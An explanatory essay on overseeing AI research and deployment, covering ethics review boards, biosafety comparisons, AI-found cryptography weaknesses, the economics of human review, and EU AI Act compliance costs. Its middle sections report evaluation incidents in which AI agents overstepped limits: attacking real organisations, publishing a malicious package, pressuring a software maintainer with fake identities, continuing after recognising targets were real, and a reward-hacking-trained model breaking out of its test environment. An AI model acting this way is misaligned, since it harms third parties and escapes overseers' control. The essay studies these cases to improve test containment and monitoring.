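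If the hospital team also interviewed nurses about how they use passwords, a board would review the interviews. It could consider whether a nurse might get into trouble for her answers, but not whether criminals might later use the agent. Under the federal rules, boards are to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. Without this limit, a board could reject a study of gun laws because its members disliked the policies the results might support.

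SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on protecting research subjects, recommends that boards also identify and seek to minimise research risks to living people who are not subjects. This could protect patients if the team tested its agent on a working hospital's network, but it probably would not cover patients harmed years later by someone else's copy of the agent. The advice is not binding, and the committee acknowledges concerns about "mission creep".

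The federal rules mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds, so a company that trains a model with its own money usually doesn't need a review board's approval.

The EU's AI Act also exempts most research. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a company's trial of a product in a working hospital. Other laws still apply, including the GDPR and criminal laws against hacking, but they do not require anyone to review a project's wider dangers beforehand.

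### Stanford's condition for grant money

Many AI projects never go to an ethics board, a gap that Stanford University began to fill in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Because these projects still need funding, the founders made the review "a gate to funding", as they put it in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. The requirement also brings in researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion, according to CASBS, a Stanford research centre. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) made the review a requirement for its grants.

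The hospital team would submit a short statement with its grant proposal, describing the project's main risks to society and to particular groups, and how the team planned to reduce them. HAI would first choose the proposals it wanted to fund, then forward them with their statements to the ethics panel. The panel would read both documents and could accept the statement or send written comments and ask for a response or a revision. For example, it might ask who could download the agent, and the team might agree to give it only to hospitals' security staff. Once the team had completed the review, HAI would release the money.

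The panel could not veto a project. The instructions to applicants in Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* left the final decision to HAI's leaders if the panel and the researchers could not agree, and described the panel's goal as "not to act as a filter". Margaret Levi, one of the founders, describes the review as "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". Researchers may be more candid with a panel that is trying to help them, but a funder that has already picked a project has some reason to side with the researchers.

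*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) reports that the panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, dual use (the possibility that others will use the work to do harm) and representation in data. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. They also wanted more help thinking through ethical and social issues.

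These results show that researchers will accept such a review, which was not obvious beforehand. They are weaker evidence that the review prevents harm, because they rely on researchers' own accounts and cannot show how the same projects would have turned out without the panel. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of running the review to advise the National Science Foundation, a major American funder. It also describes the administrative problems of setting up such a process and how the review has changed since 2020.

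### Conferences and EU funders

Machine-learning conferences review research when it is ready for publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and later replaced this requirement with a checklist. Technical reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. The organisers can ask for changes or, in rare cases, reject the paper on ethical grounds.

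Researchers' careers depend on these publications, so the threat of rejection has some influence on what they do. But a rejection would come too late to stop the hospital team from building its agent, and possibly from putting it online.

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, reviews projects before it pays for them. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions about AI, and ethics experts screen the proposals and examine the more serious cases in depth. The European Commission can write conditions into the grant agreement and check that they are met while the project is under way. If a project proves ethically unacceptable, the Commission must reject or end it, which gives it a stronger and longer-lasting power than Stanford's panel has.

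### The comparison with biosafety committees

Biologists who alter the genes of dangerous microbes face a stricter system. An American institution that receives money for such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must have a biosafety committee with at least five members, including two outsiders. The committee oversees all genetic engineering at the institution, whoever pays for it. Researchers need its approval before they start the riskier experiments, and it decides what containment they must use. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH approval.

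Some AI research closely resembles this work. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations the resulting model tended to break out of its closed test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A second AI model simulated the results of every action, so no real systems were attacked. The experiment provided useful evidence that flawed training can produce dangerous behaviour. But a biologist who made a microbe more dangerous for a similar reason would first have to satisfy a committee about containment, while no law required Anthropic to get anyone's permission.

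Deciding which experiments are dangerous would be harder for an AI committee than for a biosafety committee. Biologists sort microbes into risk groups by the diseases they are known to cause, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A committee could base containment on the most dangerous abilities the model might plausibly have, but that would make some harmless experiments slower and more expensive. The committee would also have trouble finding outside members with enough expertise.

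### Tests that reached real people

Research can also do harm before anyone applies the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered this in July 2026 during a routine test of hacking ability. Agents had to break into a simulated network, for example to find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models worked on two versions of the network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

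In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer would probably not count as a human subject under the American definition, because AISI was collecting data about the agent.

Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

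After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

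| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Kept stating that it was in a simulation and continued |
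| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually recognised this and stopped |

In all four cases, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been misled about where they were. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated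 beliefs. Its monitoring software can make the same mistake. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### What a review of such tests would examine

A statement of social risks like Stanford's would probably not have prevented these incidents, because the tests had a good purpose and the danger came from details of how the researchers ran them. A useful review would have to examine the test setup, much as a biosafety committee examines a laboratory's containment.

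AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Approval for such a test should therefore expire when researchers switch to a more capable model.

Reviewers would also need to check that the task is possible within its limits. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by breaking those limits. Agents sometimes broke the limits even when the instructions were correct, so fixing the instructions would reduce the danger but not remove it.

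Reviewers should also ask who will monitor a test while it runs. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test itself. It is now adding live monitoring that can block an action, tighter network controls, and checks that each task has a proper solution.

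Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then asked the testers to adopt similar rules. By default, tests should run without internet access, and testers should confirm this before each one. They should have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond its limits. The instructions should also state those limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if the model finds an open connection. In that situation, "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

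These rules are sensible, but the people who run the tests would mostly be checking themselves. Anthropic's experience with its training exercises shows how that can go wrong. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. In some cases, staff had dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer. An outside reviewer might be less inclined to dismiss a warning that would delay the work. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to records and staff, and AISI also plans a METR review. Both reviews come after the event, whereas a biosafety committee would have reviewed the plans beforehand.

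### Whether to publish a weakness in encryption

An experiment's results can be dangerous even if the experiment is well contained. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and private messages secure. In July Anthropic published two such findings, one of which significantly weakened a proposed method for digital signatures. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser writes that this attack would need astronomical computing resources to threaten today's systems.

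In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

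Security researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until the people responsible can fix it. Fixing a faulty program may take weeks, but replacing cryptography across the internet could take years. While the flaw stays secret, outsiders can't check whether the threat is as distant as the companies say.

The US government may have wanted this research paused as well as kept secret. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Trump administration asked the companies for a pause after they reported unexpectedly fast progress to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The next day, Constantin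 (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the research.

The NSA was considering "sweeping restrictions" on AI-powered cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin reports that researchers might need security clearances and that the agency might see their findings first. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

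The NSA has been interested in reviewing cryptography research since at least 1981, when an American study group recommended that academics voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Authors remained free to ignore the agency's advice, so mandatory clearance would restrict them much more.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave weaknesses hidden. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others share her concern. *AI encryption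 research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts say controls on research would harm national security.

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's argument because a third group could probably do the same. Her argument is weaker if the companies' work could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal it, and a thief would gain much more from a finished attack than from hints that one is possible. A pause would at least keep the companies from producing a finished attack while everyone else replaces the old encryption.

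Whether a one-year pause is worthwhile depends on how quickly rivals could find the same weaknesses by themselves. If they need three years, the pause gives defenders a safer year in which to switch, but if they need six months, it leaves defenders knowing less than attackers do. The companies could judge this better than most outsiders, but they are not publishing the exact dates of their discoveries.

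## What the constraints cost in usefulness

A pause in research prevents the discoveries researchers would have made in that time. Most constraints reduce usefulness in more ordinary ways. Reviewers keep customers waiting for each decision and refuse some actions that were correct. A developer that removes a dangerous ability may remove a useful one with it. Compliance takes up engineers' and lawyers' time, and nobody benefits from a product while its maker or a regulator holds it back.

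The harm from withholding a product is easy to overlook because the people it would have helped rarely know who they are. If a slow approval left people to drive 10 million miles on city streets that Waymo's cars would otherwise have driven, we would expect about 31 more injury crashes, based on the crash rates Waymo reports. Nobody can make the same calculation for freeways yet, so delaying approval there may prevent injuries or cause them.

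### When a review pays for itself

For a single kind of action, a company can compare the costs and benefits of review with a simple rule. Let *e* be the share of the system's actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from each one she would otherwise have let through. Let *r* be the cost of her time and the delay, *f* the share of correct actions she wrongly blocks, and *v* the value of each of those. Review pays if

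*e* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *v*

Suppose an online shop's agent orders stock from suppliers, and a human reviewer checks each order. A correct order is worth $40 to the shop. One order in 100 is wrong and costs the shop $5,000. The reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong orders and blocks 2 percent of the correct ones, and her time and the delay cost $10 per order. On average, each review prevents a loss of $30 and costs about $10.80, including 80 cents from blocking correct orders.

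If the agent improves until only one order in 1,000 is wrong, each review prevents a loss of $3 on average but still costs about $10.80. The shop breaks even on reviews when about one order in 280 is wrong.

Even at the higher error rate, this reviewer blocks more good orders than bad ones, so she would fail a test that only counted errors. Her work is still worthwhile because a bad order costs 125 times as much as a blocked good one.

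A shop with a more accurate agent could still profit from reviewing some of its orders. Suppose the shop can identify the riskiest 100 of every 1,000 orders, and these contain 80 percent of the errors.

| Orders reviewed out of 1,000 | Average loss prevented | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, when 1% are wrong | $30,000 | $10,800 | $19,200 gain |
| All, when 0.1% are wrong | $3,000 | $10,800 | $7,800 loss |
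| Riskiest 100, when 0.1% of all orders are wrong | $2,400 | $1,080 | $1,320 gain |

The shop could also choose which orders to review by how much a mistake would cost. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and the other figures unchanged, review saves money when a wrong order would cost more than about $18,000. Or the shop could make mistakes less expensive by arranging with suppliers to cancel orders within a day. If a wrong order then cost only $500, review would lose money even at an error rate of 1 percent.

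### What the rule leaves out

People who approve many actions become less careful, so the reviewer's detection rate can fall. If she caught 20 percent of wrong orders instead of 60, each review would prevent an average loss of $10 even at the higher error rate, slightly less than the review costs. A company that measured her performance only in her first hour could therefore wrongly conclude that review saves money over a whole day.

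The value of review is harder to estimate for rare disasters. If an action has a one in a million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a review that would catch 60 percent of such disasters is worth $600 per action. If the chance is one in 100 million, the review is worth $6. A company can't learn from experience which rate is right, because it would need about three million actions without a disaster to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in a million. Its estimate may also leave out losses that fall on others, such as patients whose records an agent leaks. For dangers like these, it makes more sense to deny the agent access than to rely on an estimate of what review is worth.

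The rule is also a poor guide to people's rights. A benefits agency that followed it would check large claims but not small ones, even though the poorest claimants may depend most on small payments. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions, whether or not their cases are worth a reviewer's time.

Finally, the rule assumes that errors are independent. If the shop's agent misreads one supplier's price list, it will get every order from that supplier wrong, and a reviewer who does not know the prices will miss them all. But if she spots the mistake, the shop can correct every later order too, so that one catch may be worth far more than $5,000. The shop therefore has good reason to check a small random sample as well as the riskiest orders. The sample can also reveal errors in orders that the shop had classed as safe.

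### What a doctor's veto adds

Review is hardest to justify when the system is more accurate than the reviewer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced such a system, MAI-DxO, on 22 October, the day its study appeared in *Science*. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They start with limited information, ask questions, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses, considering each test's cost and how much it would reveal.

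Researchers tested Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it diagnosed 83 percent correctly, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. General physicians diagnosed 22 percent correctly without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the tool scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. It also ordered fewer unnecessary tests, which cut the estimated cost of a diagnosis to between a third and a half.

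The doctors were at a disadvantage on the hardest cases, which hospitals normally give to specialists or to a team. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialists working together. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study in which an AI model diagnosed real patients more accurately than doctors did. The study was by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

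These comparisons do not measure what a doctor would add by checking the AI's diagnosis. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 percent of the difficult cases, so a doctor who could overrule it would improve accuracy only if she were about five times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a correct one. A general physician who always overruled it when she disagreed would lower accuracy to her own 36 percent.

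A veto could still be worthwhile if the doctor has information the system lacks. She may notice during an examination that a patient is confused, which makes the answers he gave the software unreliable. A correct diagnosis also doesn't determine the treatment, because two patients with the same cancer may reasonably make different choices about surgery.

A hospital could therefore limit the veto to decisions where it is likely to help. If the doctor and the software disagreed about a diagnosis, a further test or a specialist could settle the matter, so that neither overruled the other. The hospital could still require a doctor's agreement before an operation or a dangerous drug, where a mistake can do permanent harm, but not before a low-risk step such as a blood test.

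박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The study could measure the value of a veto if each doctor recorded her own diagnosis before seeing the software's, and then her final one. Researchers could count how often her changes corrected an error and how often they introduced one. Without those records, a hospital could not tell whether patients benefited when doctors overruled the software.

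### Removing hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also remove a dangerous ability so that nobody has to supervise its use. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The UK AI Security Institute has therefore warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

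According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model learned to hack from security material in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, though Moonshot had not deliberately trained it to do so. For the public version, the company removed the security material and tasks but kept ordinary coding tasks.

It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version.

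The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but most attackers would hardly notice. An attacker who tried two unrelated flaws would still have about a 96 percent chance of exploiting at least one. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded only 33.3 percent of the time, so improvements in training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. An attacker could also use another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

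Ordinary users seem to lose little when security material is removed from a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the released model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, as 65.7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. These scores show that a model can remain very good at programming without the security material. Measuring how much programming ability the released model lost would require running the same test on the version that kept the material.

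Defenders lose some ability too. A team that maintains old hospital software may need to exploit a flaw to learn how urgently to fix it. According to Maier, Moonshot itself argues that open models help such teams and that hacking ability should spread gradually. A developer that keeps its weights private can give the full model to defenders it has checked and block everyone else. Anyone can download an open model, so Moonshot had to choose one level of ability for both defenders and attackers.

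### What compliance with the AI Act might cost

The EU's cost estimates for high-risk systems mostly date from 2021, before anyone had to comply. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for each application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500.

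The annual sum was for the time users would spend on human oversight. At €40 an hour, a labour cost the Commission has used in later estimates, it would pay for 125 to 200 hours a year. The supermarket recruiter with 3,000 applications a week would need 150 hours to spend three minutes on each, so the year's allowance would last about a week. Either the Commission assumed much lighter oversight, or its estimate is far too low for systems that handle many cases.

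According to DataGuidance, a study the Commission ordered for the assessment estimated a higher compliance cost, about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17 percent of the total investment in AI.

Much of the early dispute was about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and checks its products. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counted the cost of setting one up, which ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) puts at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one. The Center estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, called too high.

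Both sides could be right about different companies. A medical device maker already needs such a system, so the AI Act may add little. A five-person company that sells a CV-ranking tool may have to create one from nothing.

The total also depends on how many systems are high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, questioned the assumption that only 10 percent would be, given how broadly the law defined the category. Voss wanted a new assessment.

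Four years later there was still little evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It repeats a theoretical maximum cost of about €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures, and assumes that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications are high-risk. Its new evidence came mainly from a survey of 44 companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and these companies may be better prepared than most.

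### What the Digital Omnibus might save

The European Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, mostly from two items.

The larger estimated saving was €222.75 million, from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Commission assumed that the duty cost each of 222,750 companies an average of €1,000, on top of training they would have provided anyway. It had little basis for that figure. In its survey, 36 percent of respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and another 17 percent at between €10,000 and €50,000, but large companies were overrepresented. The final law kept a weaker form of the duty, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, so companies will not save the full amount.

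The other large saving was €68 million to €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready. The Commission calculated that compliance would cost 34 percent more without standards. Its survey yields this figure if one uses the midpoint of each range, counts "over 80 percent" as 80, and treats the 40 percent of companies that gave no estimate as expecting no increase. If those companies expected the same average increase as the others, the figure would be about 57 percent and the saving up to €340 million. The Commission's table lists the saving as a yearly amount, but it ends once companies have standards to follow.

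The strongest independent criticism is that the Commission counted savings without counting costs. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) gives the example of a proposal to stop requiring providers to register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission expected this to save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year. Without the registrations, authorities might have to spend more to find wrongly classified systems. At the €30 an hour the Commission uses for public staff, the measure would cost more than it saved if the search took more than about two and a half full-time officials. The final law kept the registration requirement.

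The centre also points out that companies that had already prepared for the original deadline may face further costs from the change. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But a study for a European Parliament committee found that the changes tended to weaken data protection and the supervision of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*.

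Delay harms the people the rules are meant to protect. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) objects that the agreement postpones key safeguards. The European Commission accepted that the benefits for fundamental rights might come later, but considered this proportionate because the rules could otherwise have been unworkable or extremely expensive. It did not estimate how many people a faulty hiring or credit system might wrongly reject in the extra 16 months, so nobody can tell whether the delay was worth a few hundred million euros.

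### Innovation, adoption and the size of companies

The argument that constraints favour large companies rests mostly on fixed costs. A €10,000 compliance bill is 2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns €500,000, but 0.002 percent for one that earns €500 million. A large company can also afford lawyers to find out whether a rule applies. In a position paper on behalf of European AI companies, EAIF (2025) argued that the AI Act's timetable had proved too ambitious and that standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be ready.

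Uncertainty about the rules seems to trouble small companies more than the amount of work involved. When the European Commission consulted a panel of small businesses, 30 percent reported difficulty working out whether the AI Act applied to them and which rules they had to follow. Another 18 percent had trouble getting standards, guidance or other tools. Only 12 percent mentioned a lack of resources, and 8 percent mentioned bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. Clear guidance might help small companies more than fewer duties would.

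Postponing a rule can also create uncertainty. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* criticized the original proposal for leaving companies with a "moving target", because the Commission could have started the rules early once it judged that enough guidance was available. The final law avoids this problem by setting fixed dates.

Looser rules don't necessarily help small companies. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that large American technology companies are best placed to exploit vague rules and loopholes because they have the most money and lawyers. It quotes the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, warning against "new advantages for foreign tech incumbents". Bruegel, an economic think tank, argues in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) that repealing the data laws targeted by another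 part of the package is unlikely to change much, because those laws have had only a marginal effect on data markets.

Small companies were already using AI less than large ones before the high-risk rules applied. Figures cited by the European Commission show that 13.5 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees use AI, compared with 41 percent of large ones. Some companies may have held back because they expected the rules, but money, skills and access to data probably explain more of the gap.

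Supporters of the AI Act argue, as the Commission did in 2021, that constraints can increase adoption because people are more willing to use a product they trust. *Digital Omnibus on AI* quotes researchers who describe the Act as "guardrails, not barriers" and expect legal clarity to let companies innovate with more confidence. It also cites others who worry that some of the Act's transparency requirements could slow innovation. Nobody can test these predictions properly until the main duties apply.

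Individual products provide better evidence that constraints can help adoption. A family doctor could not have tested the retinal software properly herself, and would have had good reason to avoid it if she were liable for its mistakes. Federal authorisation and the company's acceptance of liability removed both obstacles. In California, passengers can ride in Waymo's cars because the state has a procedure for permitting driverless cars. Both products might have spread without these rules, but buyers would have had to take the companies' word that they were safe.

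A less burdensome constraint can also replace a more burdensome one. Anthropic's customers who switched to automatic review of their coding agents no longer had to spend time on manual approvals, and in the company's tests, automatic review caught far more dangerous commands than manual approval did.
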